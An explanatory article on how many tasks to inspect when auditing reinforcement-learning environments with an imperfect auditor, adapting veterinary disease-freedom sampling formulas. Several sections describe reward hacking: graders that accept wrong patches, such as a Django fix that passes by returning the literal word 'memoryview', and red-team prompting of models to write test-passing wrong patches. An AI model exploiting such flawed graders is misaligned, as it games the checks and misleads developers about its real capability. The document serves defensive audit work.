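# Sample sizes for auditing reinforcement-learning environments when the auditor misses some flaws

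## What is an environment audit, and what does it mean for the auditor to miss a flaw?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts with a program, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. An environment audit is an inspection of these tasks, before training starts, to find those whose scoring would reward the wrong behaviour. A collection can contain thousands of tasks, so auditors usually inspect a sample. The right sample size depends on how rare a flaw they want to catch and how often they recognise a flaw when it is present in a task they inspect.

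Most of the arithmetic comes from plant and animal health inspection. Plant-health officers open some of the boxes in a shipment of fruit, and vets test some of the cattle in a herd. An infested box can look healthy and a blood test can miss an infection, so statisticians in both fields have long had methods that allow for missed cases.

### Tasks, verifiers and flaws

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task consists of a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that determines how far the model met it. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, the prompt asks for a table of revenue by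 region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Some people use "environment" to mean a single task in its software container, while others use it for a whole collection of tasks. For sample-size purposes, an environment consists of the tasks, the software setting and the scoring code, and the auditor draws and inspects individual tasks.

NVIDIA's developer documentation treats "verifier", "scorer" and "grader" as synonyms for the part of an environment that turns an attempt into a reward, typically between 0 and 1. A grader may compare an answer with a key, run tests on a program, or ask another language model to judge the attempt. Developers use the same scores as benchmark results when evaluating a model and as rewards when training one, so evidence about flawed benchmarks is also relevant to training environments.

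SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks from open-source Python projects, is a good example of how this works. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and the model writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. The verifier then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch. The patch succeeds only if every test passes. The project's own fix serves as the reference solution, or "gold patch".

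A verifier of this type can accept wrong work. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task concerns binary data from a database, which Django receives inside a Python object of type "memoryview". The correct patch returns the data that the object holds. A wrong patch returns the word "memoryview" whatever the object holds, and it passes because the tests happen to use that word as their data. A model that found this patch during training would earn full reward for it.

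The opposite flaw is a verifier that rejects correct work. OpenAI's example comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to produce diagrams that show the type of each variable. The project's own fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but that name isn't in the task description. A solver who meets every requirement in the description but picks a different name fails with an import error.

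These flaws are not equally harmful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable verifiers, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. A developer might reasonably tolerate fewer tasks that accept wrong work than tasks that reject correct work. A flaw rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which kind of flaw it covers.

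Flaws that let wrong solutions pass do affect training data. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 records of coding attempts that its developers had used to train a model. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference solutions, and a language model that reviewed the differences judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. The rate is approximate because no person labelled any of the cases and two model reviewers gave rates from 6.4% to 10.5%.

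### Three ways to inspect a task

The oldest method is to read the task. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and the benchmark's 500 tasks came from that review. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers read each one, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The engineers found material defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), all of which the 2024 reviewers had let through. Most of those defects were tests that reject correct work. According to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches a year after the screening, so the reviewers had missed that type of flaw too.

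A language model can do the reading instead. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a process for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks for AI agents. One agent collects the task's files, records of past attempts and complaints from users. Another checks the task against a written list of defect types, such as tests that reject valid solutions or accept invalid ones. A third challenges that judgement and reruns the reference solution, and human maintainers decide what to repair. They repaired 28 tasks.

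Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and exploit testing before its release, but not all 28 later repairs should count as misses by those auditors. Buchanan and colleagues found drift in 43% of the repaired tasks, meaning that a software package, website or other outside resource had changed after release. An auditor who passed such a task while it still worked made no error.

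The third method is to attack the task by running wrong solutions through its verifier. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and asked for up to three patches that would pass without fixing the bug. He ran the more promising ones through the real verifier. He then compared each passing patch with the reference solution, first line by line and then by running both on a handful of inputs. The model's patches had passed the tests on 14 tasks, but the comparison showed that on three of those tasks the only passing patches were correct fixes.

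Running a solution through the real verifier in this way is confirmation by execution, and it turns a suspected flaw into a demonstrated one. Failing to break a task is much weaker evidence that the task is sound, since a more capable attacker might have succeeded. Wrong patches can expose only tests that accept wrong work, so exposing tests that reject correct work requires running correct solutions that differ from the reference. The reference alone would not have revealed the pylint flaw, because it contains a function with exactly the name that the tests expect.

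### The four possible outcomes

Whichever method the auditor uses, they either flag or pass each task, and the task is either flawed or clean, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are from an invented example in which an auditor has inspected 1,000 tasks and someone else knows which ones are flawed.

| | Flawed task | Clean task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags it | 35 | 38 | 73 |
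| Auditor passes it | 15 | 912 | 927 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The flaw rate, p, is the share of tasks that are flawed, which here is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Epidemiologists call it prevalence. Sensitivity, Se, is the probability that the auditor flags a flawed task. Here it is 35 of 50, or 70%, and the other 15 flawed tasks are the misses. Specificity, Sp, is the probability that the auditor passes a clean task, which here is 912 of 950, or 96%. The other 38 clean tasks are false alarms.

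In a real audit, the auditor sees only the right-hand column, which shows that 73 tasks drew a flag and 927 did not. Neither number gives the flaw rate. In this example, the share of tasks flagged, 7.3%, is higher than the flaw rate because false alarms outnumber misses.

Verifiers have their own error rates, but they misjudge attempts at a task, whereas an auditor misjudges the task itself. The term "false positive" can refer to either kind of error. Gupta and Joshi use it for a verifier that rewards an incorrect response, while an auditor's false positive is a flag on a clean task. "False alarm" is the safer term for the auditor's mistake.

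"Flawed" also needs a definition before anyone can count misses. Rajan counted a task as flawed if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference solution on any input he tried, which gave 11 of 49 tasks. Under a stricter rule, which required the difference to appear on an input described in the bug report, the count fell to 4. An auditor's sensitivity can differ just as much between the two definitions.

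Audit power is the probability that an audit detects at least one flawed task when the flaw rate equals the design flaw rate, the smallest rate the audit is planned to detect. It describes the whole audit and has no cell in the table. Suppose the design flaw rate is 5% and the auditor draws 20 tasks at random from a very large collection. A perfect auditor would have a 64% chance of detecting at least one flawed task, and the auditor in the table would have a 51% chance. Epidemiologists call this quantity "surveillance system sensitivity", a term used in the documentation of epiR, a statistical software package for epidemiologists.

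### Detecting flaws and estimating how many there are

An audit can have either of two aims, which call for different sample sizes. A detection audit checks whether flaws occur above a stated rate, while an estimation audit estimates the rate itself. The IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the international standard for plant-health inspection, lists detecting pests and determining the infested proportion of a shipment as separate objectives.

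The choice of tasks matters more for estimation. Under the IPPC standard, an inspector who only needs to find a pest may go straight to the boxes most likely to contain one, but such a sample doesn't support statistical inference about the whole shipment. OpenAI's 59.4% likewise describes 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing. Broken tests are probably more common among those tasks, so the figure shouldn't be read as the flaw rate of all 500. Rajan's 49 tasks aren't a random sample either, since they come from only two of the benchmark's 12 source projects.

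Detection audits, known in the auditing literature as discovery sampling, suit collections in which flaws should be rare. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes auditors who expect the inventory to comply and consider a defective item unusual. There is not yet good reason to expect this of coding environments. If 22.4% of a collection's tasks were flawed, as 11 of Rajan's 49 were, a perfect auditor would have a 95% chance of finding a flaw within the first 12 tasks, and the developer would learn very little from it. A detection audit is more useful after a repair, or for one severe type of flaw that the developer believes is absent.

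### The sample size for a perfect auditor

Take an auditor who never misses a flaw and never raises a false alarm. If a share p of the tasks is flawed, a task drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The audit detects at least one flaw in every other case, so its power is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the wanted audit power C and solving for n gives

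n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole task. For a design flaw rate of 1% and an audit power of 95%, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005. Their ratio is 298.07, so the auditor must inspect 299 tasks. At the same power a design flaw rate of 5% needs 59 tasks and one of 0.1% needs 2,995. Raising the power to 99% at a 1% flaw rate takes the sample from 299 to 459.

The 95% describes the procedure before anyone has looked at a task. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Department of Agriculture's animal-health service (APHIS), gives the example of an inspector who samples 100 shipments a month at 95% and should plan for up to five failures to detect. Similarly, a developer who audited 100 collections, each with a flaw rate of exactly 1%, would on average find no flaws in about five of them.

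The formula assumes that the collection is very large. In a small one, each clean task the auditor sets aside makes the next draw more likely to be flawed, so the auditor needs a smaller sample. With a perfect test, APHIS's version of the calculation gives a sample of 294 tasks for a collection of 10,000 and 258 for a collection of 1,000.

Estimating the flaw rate takes a larger sample than detecting a flaw. Ausvet's *Sample size to estimate a true prevalence with an imperfect test*, an online calculator for vets, requires a desired precision as well as a confidence level. With a perfect auditor, the usual formula is n = p(1 − p)(1.96/E)², where p is the expected flaw rate and E is the acceptable margin on either side of the estimate at 95% confidence. Someone who expects a flaw rate of about 1% and wants to know it to within half a percentage point needs 1,522 tasks, five times the detection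 sample.

Both calculations assume that the auditor recognises every flaw in the sample. Practice varies even within one organisation. The IPPC standard warns that inspectors generally should not assume 100% efficacy of detection, its term for sensitivity, and mentions 80% as a value they might use. IPPC's *A Practical Manual of Methodologies for Sampling of Consignments* nevertheless sets it to 100% in its table of parameters.

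The assumption fails for training environments. Rajan repeated his attack on the same 49 tasks with the same prompt and a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4 had found accepted wrong patches on 11 tasks (22.4%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs (57.8% on average), and on 35 distinct tasks across all three. So at least 24 of the 38 tasks on which the older model had found none were flawed by Rajan's definition, and the tasks had not changed between the two attacks.

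Suppose an auditor inspects 299 tasks from a large collection and finds no flaws. If 1% of the tasks are flawed and the auditor catches every flaw, this happens 5% of the time. It also happens 5% of the time if 2% are flawed and the auditor catches half the flaws, or if 10% are flawed and the auditor catches one in ten. A clean report can therefore mean few flaws or a poor auditor, and distinguishing the two requires a separate measurement of the auditor's sensitivity.

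## How many tasks must be inspected when some flaws are missed?

An auditor who misses some flaws can usually match a perfect auditor's audit power by inspecting more tasks. The required sample is roughly the perfect auditor's sample divided by the sensitivity, so an auditor who catches half the flaws has to inspect about twice as many tasks. A small collection may not contain that many tasks, in which case even inspecting all of them would not give the same power.

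### Adding sensitivity to the formula

Suppose the auditor draws one task at random from a very large collection. The task is flawed with probability p, and the auditor flags a flawed task with probability Se, so the draw produces a detection with probability p·Se. It produces no detection with probability 1 − p·Se, either because the task is clean or because the auditor misses the flaw. With a flaw rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 50%, 1,000 draws would contain about ten flawed tasks, and the auditor would flag about five of them.

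All n draws produce nothing with probability (1 − p·Se)ⁿ, so the audit power is 1 − (1 − p·Se)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the wanted power C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p·Se),

rounded up to a whole task. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, a formula sheet for vets, has the same expression with an animal in place of the task. For a design flaw rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 50% and a power of 95%, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.995) is −0.0050125. The ratio is 597.65, so the auditor must inspect 598 tasks. A perfect auditor would need 299.

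The table gives the number of tasks to inspect for 95% power in a very large collection.

| Design flaw rate | Se = 1.0 | Se = 0.8 | Se = 0.5 | Se = 0.3 | Se = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 | 199 | 598 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 299 | 498 | 1,497 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 | 998 | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 | 1,197 | 1,996 | 5,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 | 9,985 | 29,956 |

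The same numbers recur across the table because only the product p·Se matters: 299 appears wherever the product is 0.01.

Two shortcuts are accurate enough for mental arithmetic. Dividing the perfect-auditor sample by Se gives a slightly low answer. At a 10% flaw rate and 50% sensitivity, the unrounded perfect-auditor figure of 28.4 becomes 56.9, while the full formula gives 58.4. The other shortcut, n ≈ 3/(p·Se), gives a slightly high answer. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2025) traces this version to a 1994 work by Des Clers on sampling farmed fish. People call it the "rule of three" because the constant is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up to 3. For 99% power the constant is 4.6, and the 598 tasks become 919.

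If a developer plans for a perfect auditor but uses one that misses some flaws, the audit has less power than planned. With a perfect auditor, the 299-task plan has 95% power at a 1% flaw rate. Its power falls to 91% if the auditor's sensitivity is 80%, to 78% if it is 50%, and to 59% if it is 30%. At 50% sensitivity, a collection with a 1% flaw rate would pass the audit more than one time in five, while the developer believes the figure is one in twenty. Even a very good test loses a little power. Stevenson and Sergeant's *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR* gives the example of a survey of 300 animals at 1% prevalence, where a test that catches 95% of infections has a 94.3% chance of finding the disease.

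The approximate formula also helps a developer choose between auditors. Since n is close to proportional to 1/Se, the total cost of reaching a given power is close to proportional to the cost per task divided by the sensitivity. Suppose an engineer catches 80% of flaws at $20 a task and a program catches 30% at $1 a task. For 95% power at a 1% flaw rate, the engineer would inspect 373 tasks for $7,460 and the program 998 tasks for $998. The program is cheaper here even though it misses most flaws, provided that the collection is large and the program does catch 30% of the flaws the developer cares about.

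Different auditors can also share the work. Sergeant's general version multiplies together each inspection's chance of finding nothing, based on that inspection's sensitivity. If the engineer reads 200 tasks at 70% sensitivity and the program checks another 400 at 30% sensitivity, the chance that both find nothing at a 1% flaw rate is 0.993²⁰⁰ × 0.997⁴⁰⁰, or about 7%, so the combined audit has about 93% power.

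### Four assumptions

The derivation assumes that the auditor draws tasks at random. If the auditor instead skips every task whose software is slow to install, and flaws are more common in those tasks, the real power is lower than the formula gives. Inspecting more of the tasks that install quickly won't fix this.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent, meaning that missing a flaw in one task doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. But a model that has misunderstood its auditing instructions might misjudge hundreds of tasks in the same way. The extra inspections would then help much less than the formula implies.

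The calculation assumes that the sensitivity is known. An auditor who plans for 80% sensitivity at a 1% design flaw rate will inspect 373 tasks, but if the true sensitivity is 50%, the audit has 85% power instead of 95%. A careful plan must also allow for the margin of error in a measured sensitivity.

Finally, the formula assumes no false alarms (a specificity of 100%). If false alarms were possible, a single flag would not prove that a flaw exists, and the planner would have to set a cut-point, the number of flags to tolerate before concluding that the collection is flawed. Vets often deal with false alarms by confirming each positive result. During outbreaks, APHIS recommends protocols with near-perfect specificity, such as repeat tests at the original laboratory and confirmation by a second one, but warns that these protocols lower sensitivity.

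The same trade-off applies to confirmation by execution. Suppose a reader flags 70% of flawed tasks, and someone then demonstrates the flaw in 80% of those by running a solution through the verifier. If only demonstrated flaws count, the overall sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. At a 1% flaw rate, the sample rises from 427 tasks to 534. Se in the formula must therefore account for every step at which a flaw can go uncounted. APHIS defines its sensitivity figure this way, including errors in collecting, handling and shipping the specimen as well as in the laboratory test.

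### What a clean audit rules out

So far the developer has chosen a flaw rate and worked out a sample. After the audit, the developer has a fixed number of clean inspections and wants to know which flaw rates they rule out. The answer comes from solving the same equation for p, which gives an upper bound of

p = (1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)) / Se,

or about 3/(n·Se) at 95% confidence.

Suppose an auditor with a sensitivity of 50% inspects 300 tasks and finds no flaws. The 300th root of 0.05 is 0.99006, so the numerator is 0.00994, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 1.99%. The shortcut gives 3/150, or 2%. An audit of n tasks is roughly equivalent to n·Se inspections by an auditor who misses nothing, which here is 150.

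The 95% again describes the procedure. Stevenson and Sergeant treat the calculation as a hypothesis test, in which the vet starts by assuming that the disease is present at or above the design prevalence and can reject that assumption after enough negative results. A 95% probability that the flaw rate is below 2% would be a different claim, because it would also depend on what the developer had reason to expect before the audit. The design prevalence is a fixed value that the planner picks, not an estimate of how much disease there is.

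The bound can exceed 100% when the auditor inspects few tasks and misses most flaws. For example, if an auditor who catches 20% of flaws inspects 13 tasks and finds no flaws, the bound is 103%. Even if every task were flawed, this auditor would find no flaws in 13 tasks more than 5% of the time, so the audit cannot rule out any flaw rate at 95% confidence.

### Small collections

The formula treats the collection as unlimited. Sergeant considers this acceptable when the sample is less than about 10% of the collection. For larger samples, the formula overstates the number of tasks needed, sometimes giving more than the collection contains. For a collection of 100 tasks with three flawed ones and a sensitivity of 80%, it gives 124 tasks.

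Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, gave the exact calculation. Let N be the number of tasks in the collection and D the number of flawed ones. A random sample of n tasks can contain y flawed tasks, where y runs from 0 to D, and the auditor misses all y of them with probability (1 − Se)^y. With no false alarms, the audit power is therefore

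1 − Σ h(y) · (1 − Se)^y,

where the sum runs over all values of y, and h(y) is the probability that the sample contains exactly y flawed tasks. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without putting anything back:

h(y) = (D choose y) · (N − D choose n − y) / (N choose n).

"D choose y" is the number of ways to pick y items out of D.

Brunner (2020), in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals*, works through the case of 100 salamanders, three of which carry a fungus that a skin swab detects 80% of the time. Testing 79 of them is just enough for 95% power. The arithmetic behind this result is the same for 100 tasks with three flawed ones:

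| Flawed tasks in the sample of 79 | Probability | Chance that the auditor misses them all | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 100% | 0.82% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 20% | 2.05% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 4% | 1.60% |
| 3 | 48.9% | 0.8% | 0.39% |

The products add up to 4.87%, which leaves a power of 95.1%. With 78 tasks the power is 94.8%.

There is a simpler approximation that gives nearly the same answer. A particular flawed task gets into the sample with probability n/N, and the auditor then recognises it with probability Se, so it escapes with probability 1 − Se·n/N. If the D flawed tasks escaped independently of one another, all of them would escape with probability (1 − Se·n/N)^D. Setting this equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

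n = (N/Se) · (1 − (1 − C)^(1/D)).

For the salamanders this is 125 × (1 − 0.3684), or 78.95, which rounds up to 79. The flawed tasks don't escape detection quite independently, because each one in the sample leaves one fewer place for the others. Treating them as independent errs on the safe side, so the sample may be a task or so larger than necessary.

At a 1% flaw rate and a sensitivity of 50%, the approximation gives a sample of 598 tasks for an unlimited collection, 591 for a collection of 10,000, and 518 for a collection of 1,000. For a collection of 500, the size of SWE-bench Verified, it gives 451, so the auditor has to inspect about nine in ten tasks to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one of the five flawed ones.

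The size of the collection has a much greater effect when the developer's target is a number of flawed tasks rather than a share. In an APHIS example, an inspector wants to find at least one of ten infected animals with a test that catches 86% of infections. The inspector must test 59 animals from a herd of 200 and 300 from a herd of 1,000, about 30% in both cases. A developer who worries about ten exploitable tasks in a collection of any size should likewise expect a larger collection to need a larger audit.

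Sometimes N is unknown, for instance because a program writes new tasks on demand. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a guide to disease surveillance in Europe, recommends using the sample size for an unlimited population when the population size is unknown. In its example, that is 332 samples instead of 313.

### When inspecting everything is not enough

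If the auditor inspects the entire collection, every flawed task is certain to be in the sample, and the only way to find nothing is to miss all D of them. The power is then

1 − (1 − Se)^D,

and no smaller sample can do better. With three flawed tasks and a sensitivity of 50%, the ceiling is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. It is the same whether the three are among 100 tasks or 100,000. A developer who wants 95% power against three flawed tasks can't get it from one pass by this auditor.

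Because of this ceiling, 95% power is possible only if the collection contains enough flawed tasks. The minimum is two for an auditor with 80% sensitivity, five at 50%, nine at 30%, and 29 at 10%. These minimums matter most for small benchmarks and recently repaired collections. If three flawed tasks remained in Terminal-Bench 2.0 after its repairs, an auditor with 50% sensitivity who read all 89 tasks would have a one-in-eight chance of missing all three.

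AusVet's calculator returns "n>N" when the target is out of reach, which according to its documentation is most common with a low design prevalence and an insensitive test. Vets encounter this problem in practice. *Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology of Johne's disease* relied on a milk test that had a sensitivity of 52% for this intestinal infection of cattle, and assumed that 10% of the cows in an infected herd would have the disease. The researchers calculated a minimum sample for each herd and excluded herds that had no positive cows but had tested fewer than the minimum. With those figures, a herd of 100 needs about 50 tests. A herd of 30 would have three infected cows, and testing all 30 would find at least one of them only 89% of the time.

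According to Brunner, European Union rules on traded salamanders require testing every animal in consignments of up to 62. Even then, if only one animal is infected, a swab with 80% sensitivity misses it one time in five.

Some published shortcuts hide the ceiling. APHIS uses a formula from Cannon, an Australian epidemiologist, which refines the approximation above:

n = (1 − (1 − C)^(1/D)) · (N − (Se·D − 1)/2) / Se.

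Des Clers's formula for small populations is similar but handles sensitivity differently. It replaces D with Se·D throughout and drops the final division by Se. This treats an auditor who recognises half the flawed tasks as if there were half as many and the auditor recognised them all. The next table compares the results for 95% power. The exact figures in the first two rows are from Green, and the one in the third is from Brunner.

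| Collection | Exact | (N/Se) approximation | Cannon | Des Clers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 5 flawed, Se = 0.95 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| 1,000 tasks, 10 flawed, Se = 0.95 | 272 | 273 | 272 | 270 |
| 100 tasks, 3 flawed, Se = 0.8 | 79 | 79 | 79 | 71 |
| 100 tasks, 3 flawed, Se = 0.5 | impossible | 127 | 127 | 87 |

Green calls Des Clers's version a useful approximation when false alarms are rare, and it works well for the sensitive tests in the first two rows. It is inaccurate when auditors are weaker and flaws are few. In the third row, its 71 tasks give only 92% power. In the last row it returns 87 tasks, which looks feasible, although inspecting all 100 would give only 87.5% power. The other two approximations both return 127 tasks, more than the 100 that exist, so the planner can at least see that something is wrong. Auditors of training environments may well have low sensitivity,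 so Des Clers's version is a poor choice for them.

### Where the method came from

Vets developed these formulas for surveys meant to show that a population is free of a disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives two typical uses, which are testing a sample from each shipment of imported live animals and regaining a country's official disease-free status after an outbreak. The herd corresponds to the collection of tasks, an animal to a task, an infected animal to a flawed task, and the diagnostic test to the auditor. "Herd sensitivity", the probability that the survey detects an infected herd, corresponds to audit power.

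An early reference is Cannon and Roe's 1982 manual on sampling in livestock disease surveys, which the textbook chapter *Vet Epidem Chapter 2* calls excellent. AusVet's online calculator, *Sample size for demonstration of freedom (detection of disease)*, credits its version of the (N/Se) approximation to a 1988 article by MacDiarmid in a New Zealand veterinary journal.

Allowing for missed infections took longer to become normal practice. Cameron and Baldock wrote in 1998 that most surveys until then had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and that these assumptions were "virtually always invalid". They thought the problem was becoming more urgent because new international trade rules and a growing number of eradication schemes had increased demand for such surveys. Their exact formula was awkward to compute by hand, so they also published an approximation and a program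 called FreeCalc, which AusVet now offers as a web page. Cannon's formula followed in 2001, in "Sense and sensitivity". Cameron and Baldock's method is still used, for example in *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve*, a study from the Netherlands.

Infections spread, so a herd that has a disease seldom has only one case. LibreTexts' *Sampling to Detect Disease* explains that vets can therefore use the biology of a disease to decide how many infected animals a survey should be able to find. Developers can't set the design flaw rate this way, because flaws don't spread from task to task. Tasks that share a template or a piece of scoring code may share a flaw, but a flaw may just as well occur only once. Developers have to choose the rate by asking how many flawed tasks would do unacceptable harm in training.

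When animals live in separate herds, vets sample some of the herds and then some of the animals within each chosen herd. They use the power of the survey within a herd as the sensitivity for the survey of herds. Stevenson and Sergeant call this the only practical approach for such populations.

A developer who buys large batches of tasks from many suppliers could do the same. Suppose 5% of the batches are bad, 10% of the tasks in each bad batch are flawed, all other batches are clean, and the auditor catches half the flaws. Inspecting 59 tasks in a bad batch gives a 95% chance of catching a flaw. At that rate, the developer would need to inspect 62 batches, or 3,658 tasks, for a 95% chance of identifying at least one bad batch. Drawing tasks at random from the combined batches, where the overall flaw rate is 0.5%, takes only 1,197 inspections for the same chance of finding a flaw.

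Vets accept the larger number because sampling by herd is easier to organize, which Stevenson says is its main advantage. An inspector who picked animals at random would have to visit a great many farms to test a few animals at each. Opening a task from another supplier is usually much less trouble than visiting another farm, so drawing tasks at random is better unless the developer needs a verdict on each supplier it samples.

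## What do false alarms do to the calculation?

The sample sizes so far depend on the rule that a collection passes if the auditor flags nothing. If the auditor sometimes flags clean tasks, this rule can reject collections that have no flaws. Suppose an auditor with 95% specificity inspects 299 tasks from a flawless collection. On average they will raise about 15 false alarms, and the chance that they raise none is 0.95²⁹⁹, or roughly one in 4.6 million. An auditor with 99% specificity would pass the same collection only 5% of the time. For 95% of clean collections to pass a 299-task audit, the auditor could raise no more than one false alarm per 5,800 or so clean tasks.

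The number of flags also hardly helps distinguish a flawed collection from a clean one. If 1% of the tasks were flawed and the auditor caught half of them, the 299 tasks would produce 16.3 flags on average, compared with 15 from a clean collection. A developer can respond by tolerating some flags or by checking each one.

### Tolerating a few flags

The planner now has to choose both n and the cut-point, c, which is the largest number of flags at which the collection still passes. The two values must meet targets for both the audit power at the design flaw rate and the probability that a collection with no flaws passes, which vets call herd specificity.

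Each task drawn from a very large collection gets a flag with probability

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp),

where the first term covers flaws that the auditor catches and the second covers false alarms. In a clean collection only the false alarms remain, so q is 1 − Sp. The number of flags in n tasks follows a binomial distribution, and the audit power is the probability of more than c flags. For small collections, Green uses the hypergeometric distribution for the number of flawed tasks in the sample, then adds up the true and false flags.

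Green's program finds the smallest sample and cut-point as follows:

1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the smallest n that gives enough power at this cut-point. If even the whole collection isn't enough, stop with an error.
3. Calculate how often a clean collection would pass with this n and c. If that is often enough, stop.
4. Otherwise raise c by one and return to step 2. A higher cut-point always needs a larger sample, so the search never has to revisit smaller ones.

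Step 2 searches for n between two limits instead of trying every value. The program keeps an upper limit and a lower limit that is too small, and tries their geometric mean, rounded up. With a collection of 10,000 tasks, a design flaw rate of 10%, and a sensitivity and specificity of 95% each, it starts at n = 1, then tries 100, 10, 32, 18, 24, 21, 20 and 19 before settling on 20 for c = 0.

In this example a task gets a flag with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14%, if the collection is at the design flaw rate, and 5% if the collection is clean. With both targets at 95%, the search goes through these values, among others:

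| Cut-point c | Smallest n for 95% power | Chance that a clean collection passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 36% |
| 1 | 32 | 52% |
| 2 | 43 | 64% |
| 5 | 73 | 84% |
| 8 | 100 | 93.7% |
| 9 | 109 | 95.3% |

The required sample is 109 tasks, and the collection is accepted if the auditor flags nine or fewer. A clean collection would average 5.5 flags, and one with 10% flawed tasks would average 15.3. Both achieved levels are slightly above 95% because only whole numbers of animals are possible, as SRUC's *Within Herd Sample Size Calculator* explains. AusVet's FreeCalc, the older program for the same problem, also gives 109 and nine. In Green's comparison, the two programs differ mainly when the sample is close to the whole population. For a population of 40 animals with 25% prevalence and a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, Green's program gives a sample of 32 and FreeCalc gives 36.

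With no false alarms, an auditor with 95% sensitivity would need 31 tasks instead of 109. False alarms increase the sample much more when flaws are rare. For a design flaw rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 50%, an auditor who never raises a false alarm needs 598 tasks. With both targets at 95%, the sample rises to about 1,300 at a specificity of 99.9%, 5,500 at 99% and 26,500 at 95%. The auditor still catches half the flaws, but flawed tasks add so few flags that the auditor needs a very large sample to distinguish them from the usual variation in false alarms.

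Many collections don't have that many tasks. Suppose the last of those auditors inspects all 500 tasks of a benchmark that may contain five flawed ones. A clean benchmark would produce 25 flags on average, and one with five flawed tasks would produce about 27. A cut-point of 33 would let a clean benchmark pass 95% of the time, but the audit would then have only about 11% power, and Green's program would return an error.

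The 109-task plan has 95% power at a flaw rate of 10% and passes 95% of collections with no flaws, but these two targets don't set a pass rate for flaw rates in between. The plan would pass a collection with 3% flawed tasks about two times in three. The cut-point also depends on the assumed specificity. If the auditor's true specificity is 93% instead of 95%, nearly a quarter of clean collections fail. Green's program can treat sensitivity and specificity as uncertain.

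A cut-point made sense for blood tests, where the vet might have no cheap way to find out which positive animals were infected. An auditor of training tasks can usually reopen the flagged tasks, so it would make little sense to accept nine flags without checking them.

### Checking every flag

If nobody checks a flag, someone may also damage a sound task by trying to repair it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares fixed rules with a single pass by a language model for finding defects in machine-generated web environments used to train agents. The model found more defects but also led to more false repairs.

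Suppose a task counts as flawed only if a first auditor flags it and a second check agrees. If the errors of the two stages are independent, the formulas in Epitools, a set of online calculators for vets, give

overall sensitivity = Se₁ · Se₂

overall false-alarm rate = (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂).

In the earlier example, a reader caught 70% of flaws and a second check confirmed 80% of those, for an overall sensitivity of 56%. Suppose the second check is another reader, and the two have specificities of 95% and 98%. Together they wrongly flag 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of clean tasks. In 299 clean tasks, the expected number of false alarms falls from 15 with the first reader alone to 0.3 with both.

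Adding the second reviewer is usually worthwhile when flaws are rare, even though the pair catches fewer flaws than the reader does alone. With both targets at 95% and a design flaw rate of 1%, the reader alone would need to inspect about 12,900 tasks. With the second reviewer, the sample falls to about 1,200 tasks with a cut-point of three, and the second reviewer has to look at only about 70 of them. If the second check raises no false alarms, the cut-point returns to zero and the sample falls to the 534 tasks calculated earlier. Confirming flaws by execution comes close to eliminating false alarms, as long as the auditor makes sure that a supposedly wrong solution really is wrong.

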